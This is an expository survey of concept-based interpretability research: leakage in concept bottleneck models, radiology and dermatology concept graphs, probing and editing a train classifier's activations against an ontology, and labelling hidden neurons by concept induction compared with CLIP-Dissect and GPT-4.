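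Ordinary tests can miss leakage. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) compares pairs of models that predict concepts and classes about equally well but leak by different amounts. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests for leakage by retraining a model after giving each image the concept labels of another image. The labels then have no connection to the image or its class, so a model that relies on the meaning of its concepts should do no better than chance. The paper's own model showed no sign of leakage, while a model that learns its concepts without concept labels leaked strongly.

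The highest accuracy possible without leakage depends on the concepts. Huang, Li and Lin (2026) calculated this limit for skin diseases in *DermKG*. Dermatologists had labelled 3,230 images with 48 concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale", but the images had only 813 different combinations of concepts. For 11.1 per cent of the images, the only concepts were "plaque" and "erythema" (redness). Choosing the most common disease for each combination would be right 38.9 per cent of the time across 113 diseases. A concept model that scored 60 per cent on these images would have to be using information beyond the dermatologists' concepts.

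In the knowledge graph that Huang and colleagues built from these labels, 29 of the 113 diseases have the same set of typical concepts as at least one other disease, just as cars and buses have the same list of parts.

### A radiologist's table as the concept layer

*Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan, 2026) builds medical knowledge into the step from findings to diagnosis. A radiologist rated the link between each of 11 findings and each of six diagnostic labels as strong, weak or absent. An enlarged heart, for example, has a strong link to cardiac failure and no link to pneumonia. The ratings form a small expert graph in which 21 of the 66 possible pairs are linked.

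The team used 40,083 chest X-rays with their written reports. A program searched the reports for phrases on the radiologist's lists and used them to label the findings and diagnoses. The team then trained a network to predict the findings from the X-rays.

To get from findings to diagnoses, the model first describes the opposite direction, from diseases to the findings they cause. Let $\eta_{jk}$ be the strength of the link from disease $j$ to finding $k$, and $b_k$ the chance that the finding appears for some other reason. If $D$ is the set of diseases a patient has, the probability of finding $k$ is

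$$P(c_k = 1 \mid D) = 1 - (1 - b_k)\prod_{j \in D}(1 - \eta_{jk}).$$

Each disease can independently cause the finding, which is absent only if none of them does. Suppose a patient has a pleural effusion (fluid around the lung), which has a strength of 0.7 for "pleural disease", and pneumonia, which has a strength of 0.1. If $b_k$ is 0.05, the probability of the finding is 1 − 0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9, or about 0.74. To make a diagnosis, the model compares all combinations of diseases by how common they are and how well they account for the predicted findings.

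Rafferty and colleagues trained one version that could use only the radiologist's links, with starting strengths based on the radiologist's ratings. Another started with equal strengths for all pairs and learned from the data alone. They compared the average learned strengths with the ratings.

| Radiologist's rating | Only the radiologist's links | All links allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.73 | 0.58 |
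| Weak | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| None | 0 | 0.09 |

The restricted version agrees better with the radiologist, but this is weak evidence that it learned better reasons, because the restriction set some of its strengths to zero and the others started from the radiologist's ratings. The unrestricted version is the more informative test because it was not given the table. Its strengths fall in the order the radiologist would expect, so the reports contain much of the same knowledge.

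A few of its links are absurd, however. The strength from pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) to "unremarkable" was 0.46, although a collapsed lung makes an X-ray abnormal. Rafferty and colleagues suggest that such links may be correlations specific to the dataset. The labelling program could create them by giving an X-ray both labels when its report describes a collapsed lung but calls the heart "unremarkable". If so, the comparison with the expert table exposed a fault in the labels.

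The restriction did not reduce accuracy, measured by AUC. This is the chance that an X-ray with a diagnosis gets a higher score than one without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The restricted version reached 0.80, the unrestricted one 0.76, and an ordinary network of the same type as the findings network 0.68. The ordinary network looks like a weak baseline. The bottleneck models get all their information from the same X-rays through the same type of network, so an ordinary network should be able to come closer with better training.

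One radiologist wrote the table, and no clinicians have yet judged the explanations. Rafferty and colleagues instead checked whether the findings that contributed most to a diagnosis also appeared in the written report. The restricted version did best on this check when an explanation could contain only a few findings.

### Concepts from hundreds of thousands of report phrases

A table of 11 findings leaves out most of what radiologists write. In *Auditable CT phenotyping through report-derived radiological observations*, Wu, Witschey and colleagues (2026) extracted 376,194 short observations from CT reports and used a language model to turn each into a list of numbers. Their system describes a new scan by its similarity to these observations, and a linear classifier uses those similarities to predict the diagnoses in the patient's health record. For each of 221 diagnoses, they ranked the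 observations by how closely each matched what the classifier had learned.

A phrase about calcified arteries ranked first for 20 diagnoses, including osteoporosis, urinary tract infection and major depressive disorder. Radiologists do not diagnose depression from calcified arteries, but the calcification and many of these diagnoses may both be related to age. Wu and colleagues call such phrases only candidates for false clues, because the ranking describes the classifier as a whole and does not show what it used for a particular patient.

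Wu and colleagues then limited the classifier to observations that rules based on clinical knowledge allowed for each diagnosis. For the 86 diagnoses where this was possible, the average AUC was 0.751, compared with 0.741 with all observations. They conclude that a classifier can change its reasons without losing accuracy. Leakage could also explain the result, because half of the diagnoses kept more than 1,700 observations, each with a continuous similarity score, and that many scores could still contain information about calcified arteries or age. Retraining with shuffled observations, or checking whether the limited classifier's output still varies with the amount of calcification, would help decide between the two explanations.

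### A clinical graph without a neural network

Leakage is less of a concern if explicit rules produce the conclusion from recorded facts. *Proof-Grounded Patient-Specific Clinical Explanations from Knowledge-Graph Reasoning* (Das, Sil and Sarkar, 2026) describes such a system for dengue, malaria and influenza. The system builds on a training-free reasoner from Das's *Training-Free Clinical Reasoning through Medical Ontologies and Cognitive Mapping* (2026) that compares a patient's symptoms and test results with a clinical knowledge graph. The reasoner is not a neural classifier, and it starts from tables of patient data, so it does not have to derive findings from pixels.

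The system produced explanations for 11,289 patients, with one trace per patient for each of the three diseases. Each trace lists the rules the system applied, with the facts and conclusions for each rule. Das and colleagues describe the traces as partial records rather than full proofs, because some steps list at most eight features and omit one of the conditions the program checked. In a sample of 90 traces, they introduced 450 deliberate errors, such as a false fact about the patient or a nonexistent rule, and an automatic checker found them all.

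Their system also records separately whether a feature was measured, how completely the graph represents it, and whether it supports the disease. The zeros in the knee data conflate these. When Das and colleagues treated incomplete or negative evidence as missing, the recommendations changed in 20 of the 90 traces. In ten of those 20, the system no longer recommended urgent review because it counted a partly represented warning sign of dengue as unmeasured.

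Das and colleagues conclude that they have shown that the system's structure can be audited, and that its clinical correctness needs a separate evaluation. The two clinicians on the team reviewed the recommendations for tests and care, but not the medical knowledge used to produce the disease scores. If the graph links a symptom to the wrong disease, the trace will show that link, but someone with medical knowledge must still spot the error.

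## Drawings of trains: reading an ontology's concepts from a trained network

The knee networks could report bone spurs because Koh and colleagues had trained them to, but most classifiers are trained to predict only their final classes. In *Aligning Artificial Neural Networks and Ontologies towards Explainable AI*, de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite (2021) left three such classifiers unchanged and trained small extra networks to read an ontology's concepts from the classifiers' activations. A reasoning program then used the ontology to deduce the classifier's output from those concepts.

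### The trains and their ontology

The classifiers sort computer-generated drawings of trains. The drawings vary in the number, size and shape of the wagons, the thickness of their walls and many other details, and some pixels are missing. A passenger car is a wagon with at least one circle inside, a freight wagon contains other shapes, and an empty wagon contains none. A reinforced car has two walls on each side. These concepts define three types of train:

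| Type | Trains that belong to it |
|---|---|
| A | War trains (a passenger car and a reinforced car) and empty trains |
| B | Passenger trains (one long passenger car, or at least two of any length) and long freight trains |
| C | Mixed trains (a freight wagon, a passenger car and an empty wagon) and rural trains (an empty wagon, a freight wagon or passenger car, and no long wagon) |

De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite trained one network for each type of train. Each network learned from 25,000 images, labelled only by whether the train was of that type, and was about 99 per cent accurate on 10,000 new images.

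They also wrote an ontology for the trains. Two of its axioms matter most for type B. In these, $\equiv$ means "exactly when", $\sqcap$ means "and", and $\sqcup$ means "or":

- $\mathrm{LongFreightTrain} \equiv \mathrm{LongTrain} \sqcap \mathrm{FreightTrain}$
- $\mathrm{TypeB} \equiv \mathrm{PassengerTrain} \sqcup \mathrm{LongFreightTrain}$

A train is long if it has at least two long wagons or at least three wagons of any length, and it is a freight train if it has at least two freight wagons. These axioms are true by definition, unlike the claim that an arch is typical of a style, which art historians can dispute. If a network's reasoning differs from the axioms, the difference is therefore not due to an error in the ontology.

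### Mapping networks

A mapping network receives the activations from the last part of a train classifier, about 10,500 numbers per image. It outputs a number between 0 and 1 for one concept, such as "freight train". De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite tried two designs, one with a single unit and one with three layers of 10, 5 and 1 units. They trained each mapping network on 800 labelled images, used 200 more for validation and tested it on another 1,000.

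Someone with 800 labelled images could also train an ordinary image classifier to recognize freight trains directly. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite tried this with 22 designs. The mapping networks were usually more accurate, especially with few labelled images, so the train classifiers had already learned part of what is needed to recognize the concepts.

*On the Performance of Concept Probing* (De Sousa Ribeiro, Leote and Leite, 2025) supports this with a later measurement. A linear classifier, which only computes a weighted sum of its inputs, predicted the train concepts from the images with 52 per cent accuracy, barely better than guessing, but reached 84 per cent on traffic signs. Reading a concept from a traffic-sign network is therefore weaker evidence that the network has learned to compute it than reading one from a train network, because much of the information is easy to get from the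 pixels.

### Relevant and irrelevant concepts

A classifier for type B has no need to recognize wagons with open roofs, since they don't affect the type. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite expected concepts to be readable if they were relevant to the classifier's task, and they defined relevance through deduction. Let $T$ be the ontology's TBox, its general axioms. A concept $C_1$ is relevant to a concept $C_2$ if there is some set $A$ of simple facts for which

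- $(T, A) \not\models C_2(x)$
- $(T, A \cup \{C_1(x)\}) \models C_2(x)$
- $(T, A \cup \{C_1(x)\}) \not\models \bot$

The symbol $\models$ means "implies", and $\bot$ is a contradiction. There must be a situation in which the facts alone do not imply $C_2$, but adding $C_1$ makes them imply it and leaves them consistent.

For example, "freight train" is relevant to type B. If we know only that a train is long, we cannot deduce its type, but if we also learn that it is a freight train, we can deduce that it is type B. The third condition is necessary because a contradiction implies everything. Without this condition, we could start from the fact that a train has no open-roofed wagon, add that it has one, and "deduce" type B, so every concept would be relevant.

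Taken literally, the definition treats a concept and its opposite differently. Having no long wagon helps show that a train is rural, and therefore of type C, but none of the published axioms leads from having a long wagon to type C. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite still count "has a long wagon" as relevant to type C. This is reasonable, because a mapping network that recognizes trains with long wagons also recognizes trains without them.

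They tested 11 concepts on all three classifiers. The mapping networks were generally most accurate for relevant concepts and least accurate for irrelevant ones, and none could read "has an open-roofed wagon". There were two notable exceptions:

- "Has a long wagon" was less readable from the type B classifier, although it is relevant. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite explain that it is redundant once the classifier has learned "long train" and "passenger train".
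- "Long train" was readable from the type C classifier, although it is irrelevant. Most type C trains in the dataset happen to be long.

The second exception is the kind of accidental association that a check against expert knowledge should find.

### What the mapping networks respond to

A mapping network might predict "passenger car" from a meaningless pattern in thousands of activations. To check for this, de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite moved a grey square across each image and recorded how the mapping network's output changed. When the square covered a train's only passenger car, the output for "has a passenger car" fell. On a train with two long wagons, the output for "has a long wagon" fell only when the square partly covered both, which is correct because one long wagon is enough.

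They made 1,200 such maps from 12 mapping networks and 100 images, and judged by eye that they could understand the result precisely for 94 per cent of the images. However, they knew which concept each map was supposed to show, which makes a sensible interpretation easier to find. Asking other people to guess the concept from the map would have been a stricter test.

They also looked for the activations that each mapping network needed. Their procedure starts at the layer nearest the output, trains a mapping network, removes the least important fifth of its inputs and trains it again. When this stops helping, it moves back a layer and takes the best set of inputs along. These are five of the twelve results:

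| Classifier | Concept | Activations kept | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | Empty train | 2 of 10,480 | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| Type A | War train | 4 of 10,480 | 97.2% | 99.3% |
| Type B | Passenger train | 1,107 of 10,464 | 94.9% | 94.3% |
| Type B | Has a freight wagon | 2,374 of 10,464 | 96.8% | 96.3% |
| Type C | Mixed train | 14 of 10,608 | 94.8% | 97.5% |

On average, about 5 per cent of the activations were enough, but few concepts were close to that average. Six needed 14 activations or fewer, and the other six needed between 453 and 2,374. The six that needed more included all four concepts for type B, among them "passenger train", which is half of that type's definition.

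### From concepts to a justification

After the mapping networks predict which concepts are present, a reasoning program searches for a justification, a minimal set of axioms and facts that implies the classifier's output. Let $O'$ contain the ontology and the facts from the mapping networks, and let $\varphi$ be the output. A justification $J$ is a subset of $O'$ such that $J \models \varphi$ and no proper subset $J' \subset J$ implies $\varphi$.

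In the example that de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite give, the type B classifier correctly recognizes a train, $i_1$. The mapping networks report that $i_1$ is a long train and a freight train but not a passenger train. The deduction has two steps:

1. $\mathrm{LongTrain}(i_1)$ and $\mathrm{FreightTrain}(i_1)$ imply $\mathrm{LongFreightTrain}(i_1)$.
2. $\mathrm{LongFreightTrain}(i_1)$ implies $\mathrm{TypeB}(i_1)$.

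The justification consists of the two facts in step 1 and the two axioms for type B. The deduction fails if any one of these four statements is removed. The fact that $i_1$ is not a passenger train is not used in the deduction, so it is not in the justification. An output can have several justifications. If a train is both a long freight train and a passenger train, either fact explains why it is of type B.

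De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite looked for justifications for 1,000 images of each type. They counted a justification as correct if the mapping networks had read all the concepts in it correctly.

| Classifier | All justifications correct | Some correct | None correct | No justification found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 85.5% | 14.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Type B | 94.2% | 2.1% | 0.7% | 3.0% |
| Type C | 90.6% | 8.9% | 0.1% | 0.4% |

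The program found at least one correct and one incorrect justification for 14.3 per cent of the type A trains. A user who sees only one justification may therefore get an incorrect one, even though the classification is right.

Wrong readings can also contradict each other. If the mapping networks classify a train as empty but also as having a passenger car, these facts conflict with the ontology, and any conclusion then follows in standard logic. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite expect such problems to be more common outside a controlled dataset. They suggest known remedies, such as removing as few observations as possible to restore consistency.

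### Readable concepts and used concepts

A correct justification is true of the picture, but it may not describe how the classifier reached its output. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite acknowledge this, calling their justifications plausible and comparing them to the reasons people work out for a choice only after someone asks.

The high percentages in the table do not change this. If we replaced the mapping networks with a person who labelled every concept correctly, all the justifications would be correct but would contain no information about the classifier beyond its output.

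The method also has difficulty finding bad reasons, because every justification follows from the ontology. Suppose the type C classifier relied on the train's length, a false clue. No axiom leads from "long train" to type C, so length could never appear in a justification. The program would instead find that the train was mixed or rural, which would usually be true. In the façade experiment, by contrast, the classifier's graph could contain a link that the experts rejected.

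We cannot tell from the mapping network's accuracy whether the type C classifier relies on length. The mapping network could predict "long train" accurately because the classifier uses that concept, or because the mapping network detects signs of type C in the activations and most type C trains are long.

In *Logic Based Explanations for Neural Networks*, Leite, de Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues also tried learning the rules instead of taking them from the ontology. A program looks for rules that predict the classifier's output from the concepts that the mapping networks identify. For type B, it found "a long freight train, or a passenger train that is not empty". The last condition is redundant because a passenger train is never empty. The rules matched the outputs of the three classifiers in 98.7 to 99.7 per cent of cases. Learned rules can differ from the experts' rules, so they could reveal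 that a classifier relies on length. But they are based on which concepts and outputs occur together, so they could also mention length even if the classifier ignored it.

### The debate about probes

Mapping networks are a kind of probe, a classifier that reads a concept from another network's activations. Researchers disagree about how powerful a probe should be. Pálsson and Björnsson (2024) summarize the concerns in *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents*: a powerful probe may learn a concept that the original network never learned, while a simple one may miss a concept that the network represents in a complicated way. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite allowed mapping networks with several layers because they considered linear probes too weak for most concepts in an ontology.

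Applying a probe to an untrained network can show how much of the probe's accuracy comes from the probe itself. If it is just as accurate there, training did not put the concept into the activations. In the train experiment, the irrelevant concepts provide a similar comparison. Mapping networks with the same design and number of examples mostly failed to read them, so these probes were not powerful enough to recover just any concept.

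Even a good probe does not show that a concept matters to the output. *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (2023) argues that units may activate when a concept is present without playing the causal role people associate with it. Pálsson and Björnsson tested this in Stockfish, a leading chess program. They trained versions of its network without positions that showed a given concept, such as only one player having a queen, and measured how well each version played. For comparison, they invented a concept that should be useless, having exactly five pawns on dark squares. They concluded that linear probe accuracy is a somewhat unreliable sign of a concept's importance.

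Removing a concept from a trained network's activations is a more direct test, but it is hard to do cleanly. Pálsson and Björnsson cite work in which removal guided by probes left some of the concept behind and sometimes destroyed other useful information. In another experiment they cite, later layers recovered part of what researchers had removed.

### Changing the activations

De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite (2023), in *On Modifying a Neural Network's Perception*, tested whether the type A classifier uses the concepts by changing its activations. If the classifier uses "reinforced car", then activating the right neurons should have the same effect as adding a reinforced car to the drawing. The method has three steps:

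1. Score each neuron by how well its activations separate images with the concept from images without it.
2. Select the neurons whose scores exceed a threshold.
3. Replace their activations with values typical of images that have the concept, or of images that lack it, and let the network finish its calculation.

One of the scores they tried is

$$r = 1 - \int \min\bigl(f_P(a),\, f_N(a)\bigr)\,da,$$

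where $f_P$ and $f_N$ are the distributions of the neuron's activation $a$ with and without the concept. The score is 1 if the distributions do not overlap and 0 if they are identical. With fixed thresholds, de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite found between 9 and 22 neurons for each of four relevant concepts, out of about two million neurons in the network. They found none for four irrelevant concepts.

De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite (2025), in *On Modifying the Perception of a Neural Network*, measured how accurately each of the 20 best neurons for a concept could predict it on its own. The average accuracy was 97 to 99 per cent for the relevant concepts and 60 to 67 per cent for three of the irrelevant ones. It was 84 per cent for "mixed train", which is also irrelevant to type A. This is not surprising, because a mixed train has a passenger car and is never empty, and both of those facts are relevant.

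They then added or removed a concept by setting the activations to their medians over images with or without it, and checked the output. For example, a train with a passenger car but no reinforced car is not a war train. If it isn't empty either, adding "reinforced car" should change the output to type A. The table gives the percentage of images for which the output matched the ontology's prediction.

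| Concept | Added, output should stay the same | Added, output should change | Removed, output should stay the same | Removed, output should change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty train | 100.0% | 99.6% | 98.4% | 100.0% |
| Passenger car | 98.8% | 92.8% | 99.0% | 91.0% |
| Reinforced car | 99.0% | 99.8% | 99.4% | 92.0% |
| War train | 100.0% | 97.6% | 99.8% | 100.0% |

This is much better evidence that the classifier uses the concepts than a mapping network can provide. If removing "reinforced car" changes the output, the output depended on those neurons. The cases where the output should stay the same are just as important, because a neuron that only indicated "type A" might be mistaken for an "empty train" neuron. Switching it off would wrongly change the output for war trains too.

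De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite's method of choosing neurons favours those that have the desired effect, which makes the result somewhat less impressive. They set each threshold by checking, on separate images, which selection of neurons made the output change as the ontology predicts. Repeating the whole procedure with shuffled concept labels would show how much of the success comes from selecting neurons this way.

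The experiments also led de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite to conclude that the classifier had learned one of the ontology's rules in only one direction. An empty train has no passenger cars, which logically also means that a train with a passenger car is not empty. When they added "empty train" to 1,000 images of trains with passenger cars, a mapping network stopped detecting a passenger car in 95.6 per cent of them. When they added "passenger car" to 1,000 images of empty trains, a mapping network stopped detecting an empty train in only 2 per cent.

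The 95.6 per cent could also arise because the mapping network for passenger cars reads some of the neurons that the researchers changed to add "empty train". Its output could then change even if the classifier itself did not connect the two concepts. Repeating the test with a mapping network that cannot read those neurons would show whether this is the case. The 2 per cent is harder to dismiss, and it suggests that an ontology can describe a classifier's outputs almost perfectly without describing its internal calculations.

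Changing activations can also help find the cause of an error. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite looked at type A trains that the classifier had missed and in which a mapping network had failed to detect a reinforced car. Adding the concept to the activations corrected the classifier's output for 96.1 per cent of these trains. The same procedure corrected the output for 98.7 per cent of trains when the undetected concept was a passenger car.

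### Photographs and larger networks

De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite repeated the test with photographs of German traffic signs. They trained a network to distinguish four kinds of sign and used two concepts from the international convention on road signs, "black symbol" and "black band". For example, adding a black band to a "road closed" sign should change the output to "end of all restrictions". The output changed correctly in 91 to 98 per cent of the cases where it should have changed.

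They also tried MobileNetV2, a network with about seven million neurons that classifies photographs into 1,000 kinds of object. This time the concept was the face of a Rhodesian ridgeback, a breed of dog. The network recognized 70 per cent of the ridgebacks in the original photographs and 36 per cent after the researchers covered the faces. When they kept the faces covered but added the face concept to the activations, it recognized 64 per cent.

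Covering the faces shows that the network uses them. The recovery to 64 per cent is less informative because the concept is so close to the class. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite chose the neurons using photographs of ridgebacks with visible faces, so some of the neurons may respond to the breed in general. Activating those would raise the score for "Rhodesian ridgeback" even if they had nothing to do with faces. A concept shared by many breeds, such as "floppy ears", would avoid this problem.

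Researchers also use probes on larger classifiers. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues studied them on eight networks, the largest with 85.8 million parameters, compared with about half a million for each train classifier. They had to relabel some of the bird photographs because the original concept labels were unreliable. Label quality matters for any comparison with an expert graph because the labelled examples determine what a probe's concept means. If annotators often mark orange bellies as yellow, a probe for "yellow belly" will learn to do the same.

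In a large network, researchers also have to choose which layer to probe. *Concept Probing* (de Sousa Ribeiro, Leote and Leite, 2025) shows that a probe's accuracy depends strongly on this choice and proposes a way to make it automatically. Low accuracy at one layer therefore does not show that the network lacks the concept.

The layer may still matter for the concept. Jamesrahenry's 2026 blog post *Enter The Concept Allocation Zone (CAZ)* describes regions of layers in which standard methods detect no sign of a concept. The post, which covers 34 models, reports that disabling these regions had a causal effect in 93 to 100 per cent of trials. That figure should be compared with the effect of disabling other parts of the same models, because a large disruption can affect almost any output.

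Researchers read and change concepts in language models in similar ways. *What are They Thinking?* (2026) trains probes on sentences with and without a concept. It starts from sentence templates that were not written for any particular concept, so the probe is less likely to learn some other difference between the two groups. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) describes many ways to change the activations, including adding a fixed vector to a layer or removing the part that represents a concept.

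The size of the change also matters. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025), which deals with image networks, gives two options for the new value: the average for examples with the concept, or a value near the top of the range. An extreme value might change the output even if ordinary variation in real images has little effect, so the average is safer for testing what a classifier normally uses.

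All these methods require someone to choose the concept first. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that probes can therefore find only what researchers are already looking for. If a train classifier relied on the background of the drawings, a mapping network for every concept in the ontology would not reveal it. To find it, researchers would have to start from the neurons and look for a name afterwards.

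## Scene and crop photographs: finding names for hidden neurons

Concept induction starts with a neuron and searches a knowledge graph for a description of the images that activate it, so nobody has to choose a concept in advance. Pascal Hitzler's group at Kansas State University has used this method since 2023 to name neurons in networks that classify photographs of scenes. In November 2026, Abhilekha Dalal and two colleagues applied it to photographs of crops.

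Network Dissection, which Bau and colleagues presented in 2017, is the forerunner of this work. It marks the regions of an image where a neuron responds strongly and compares them with regions that people have labelled pixel by pixel as a colour, texture, material, part, object or scene. It then names the neuron after the label that overlaps best. Pixel-level labels are expensive, and most collections of photographs lack them. Concept induction needs only a list of the objects in each image and can also use more general names that no annotator wrote down.

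### From activations to a description

For each neuron, the researchers collect a set $P$ of positive examples, which activate it strongly, and a set $N$ of negative examples, which activate it weakly or not at all. The object lists for these images and a hierarchy of classes together form an ontology $K$. The search looks for a description $E$ with

$$K \models E(p) \text{ for all } p \in P, \qquad K \not\models E(n) \text{ for all } n \in N.$$

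The ontology has to imply that the description is true of every positive example, and it must not imply this for any negative example.

Suppose a neuron responds to six images as follows:

| Image | Activation | Annotated objects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | strong | skyscraper, road |
| 2 | strong | house, tree |
| 3 | strong | hotel, sky |
| 4 | weak | bed, lamp |
| 5 | weak | road, tree |
| 6 | weak | sink, tap |

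The first three images have no annotated object in common. But if skyscrapers, houses and hotels are buildings in the hierarchy, the ontology implies that each of these images contains a building. It doesn't imply this for the other three, so $\exists\,\mathrm{contains}.\mathrm{Building}$, or "contains a building", is a solution. It would still be a solution if image 5 had a distant house that the annotators overlooked, because the second condition only requires that the ontology does not imply that the image contains a building.

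Descriptions rarely separate real positive and negative examples perfectly, so the search ranks them by coverage, the share of all examples they classify correctly. Coverage can be misleading when negative examples far outnumber positive ones. With 10 positive and 990 negative examples, a description that fits no image has a coverage of 0.99.

### A fast search through two million classes

Hitzler's group uses a hierarchy of about 2 million classes drawn from Wikipedia's categories. The group links an object in an image to a class if their names match exactly. This gives the search a huge vocabulary, but the hierarchy is not an expert graph. It includes the fact that a skyscraper is a building, but it contains no judgment from an architect or anyone else about whether a skyscraper is a good reason to classify a photograph as a street.

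DL-Learner, an established program for concept induction, is too slow for a search of this size. It repeatedly refines a candidate description, each time running a separate reasoning program to find which examples the description fits. *Efficient Concept Induction for Description Logics* (Sarker and Hitzler, 2018) presents a faster program, ECII, which uses the reasoning program only once per run. That single call finds every class each object belongs to, for example that a skyscraper is also a building. ECII can then check a candidate by looking up the objects in each class and counting the images that contain them.

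ECII is much faster than DL-Learner, but it examines only certain kinds of description and can miss good ones. On an ontology of scene photographs with 7,300 axioms, DL-Learner found perfect descriptions in 983 seconds on average, while ECII took 21 seconds and reached an accuracy of 0.67. On a larger ontology with 12,193 axioms, DL-Learner's best description after 75 minutes was "contains something", which had an accuracy of 0.375, while ECII reached 0.94 in 51 seconds. The Wikipedia hierarchy is more than a hundred times larger than this second ontology.

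### Naming the neurons of a scene classifier

Dalal, Sarker and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning*, trained the ResNet50V2 network to sort photographs into ten kinds of scene, including bathrooms, highways and streets. The photographs came from ADE20K, a public collection with detailed object annotations, but the network did not receive the annotations. It classified 86 per cent of the validation images correctly.

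The researchers examined the last hidden layer, which has 64 neurons, because neurons near the output tend to respond to whole objects rather than to lines or textures. They ran 1,370 photographs through the network. An image was a positive example for a neuron if it produced at least 80 per cent of the neuron's highest activation, and a negative example if it produced at most 20 per cent. They left out the images in between. Fourteen neurons never responded, and ECII found a label for each of the other 50.

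Neuron 1 had the label "crosswalk". To test it, the researchers searched Google Images for crosswalks and ran 186 of the pictures through the network. The neuron responded to 88.7 per cent of them, and to 28.9 per cent of the pictures found by searching for other neurons' labels. The researchers counted a label as confirmed if its neuron responded to at least 80 per cent of the label's own pictures, and 20 labels met that threshold.

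They then tested the confirmed labels on held-back pictures with the Mann-Whitney test, which ranks all the pictures by activation and checks whether those that match the label rank higher than chance would explain. Nineteen of the 20 labels passed, 17 of them with a p-value below 0.00001. The label that failed was "building", whose neuron responded to 81 per cent of the pictures of buildings but also to 73 per cent of the others.

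Coverage poorly predicts whether a label will be confirmed. All 50 labels had coverage above 0.96, yet 30 were not confirmed. The label "paper towels, jar" had coverage of 0.999, but its neuron responded to none of the 87 pictures found with that label.

The standard for confirming a label is also weaker than the 2023 paper states. The paper defines a response as at least 80 per cent of the neuron's highest activation, which is 8.72 for the crosswalk neuron. But it counts 43 of the 47 held-back crosswalk pictures as responses although their median activation was 4.13, so the threshold must have been lower. *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* (Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler, 2024) lists the same percentages as activations above zero. A confirmed label therefore means that most pictures of the object activate the neuron at least slightly.

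Searching the web for test pictures causes further errors, because pictures of the wrong thing can make a correct label fail. In the pilot experiment in *Explaining Deep Learning Hidden Neuron Activations using Concept Induction* (Dalal, Sarker and colleagues, 2023), a search for "edifice" returned pictures of a watch with that name, and the researchers left them in the results.

### Comparison with CLIP-Dissect and GPT-4

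*On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods* (Dalal, Rayan and colleagues, 2024) compares ECII's labels with those from two other methods. The first, CLIP-Dissect, uses CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, to score how well each image fits each of 20,000 common English words. It then gives a neuron the word whose scores best match the neuron's activations, so it needs no annotated images. For the second, the researchers gave the language model GPT-4 lists of the objects in images that activated a neuron strongly and in images that activated it weakly, and asked what distinguished the first group.

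| Method | Neurons with a confirmed label | Passed the statistical test | Different labels among these |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept induction | 20 | 19 | 18 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| GPT-4 | 27 | 25 | 14 |

GPT-4 named the most neurons. One of its two failures may be a misprint, since the published z-score of −2.4 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.016, not the 0.164 in the table. Dalal and colleagues still rank concept induction first because it produced the largest number of different labels. They count 19 for concept induction and 5 and 12 for the other two methods, although their tables give 18, 5 and 14.

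Varied labels are useful only if the neurons differ. Four of GPT-4's 25 successful labels were "Street Scene", and if all four neurons respond to street scenes, it is correct to give them the same name. More specific labels would still be much more valuable for checking the classifier's reasons. Classifying a photograph as a street because it shows a street scene is circular, whereas crosswalks are a sensible reason for that classification.

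The tests do not show that the specific labels are the right ones. For two neurons, the labels from concept induction and GPT-4 fit about equally well:

| Neuron | Label | Response to the label's pictures | Response to other pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Crosswalk (concept induction) | 88.7% | 28.9% |
| 1 | Street scene (GPT-4) | 92.1% | 29.9% |
| 8 | Shower stall and cistern (concept induction) | 100.0% | 53.2% |
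| 8 | Bathroom (GPT-4) | 98.8% | 47.9% |

The published test for "crosswalk" compares pictures of crosswalks with a mixture that includes teapots and shower stalls. Most pictures of crosswalks show streets, so a neuron that responds to streets in general would pass. The pictures that wrongly activated neuron 1 included roads with cars, and the researchers suspected that other parts of the road had triggered it. Testing the neuron on streets without crosswalks would help to decide whether "street" or "crosswalk" is the better label.

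A second comparison in the 2024 paper tested whether all 64 neurons together contained enough information to recognize each label. The researchers trained a small classifier for each label, much like a mapping network. With linear classifiers, the average accuracy was 91.5 per cent for the labels from concept induction, 91.6 per cent for CLIP-Dissect and 87.6 per cent for GPT-4. The difference between the first two was not significant. The paper also reports 96.0 per cent for the best 22 labels from concept induction, a number chosen to match the 22 labels from CLIP-Dissect, but selecting the best from a longer list after the test would improve any method's score.

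Dalal and colleagues also argue that concept induction is easier to trust because its steps are logical deductions, while CLIP and GPT-4 are themselves black boxes. A person can trace why ECII preferred a label, but must still test the label on new pictures to find out whether it fits the neuron, and that test works equally well for a label from a black box. GPT-4 is also several generations old, so its result is weak evidence of how well current language models would do.

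### Repeating the experiment

In *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*, Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2026) repeated the procedure with another network, InceptionV3, and another collection of scene photographs, SUN2012. They confirmed labels for 32 of the 64 neurons, and 29 passed the statistical test. The method therefore doesn't depend on one network or collection, although the same group carried out both experiments.

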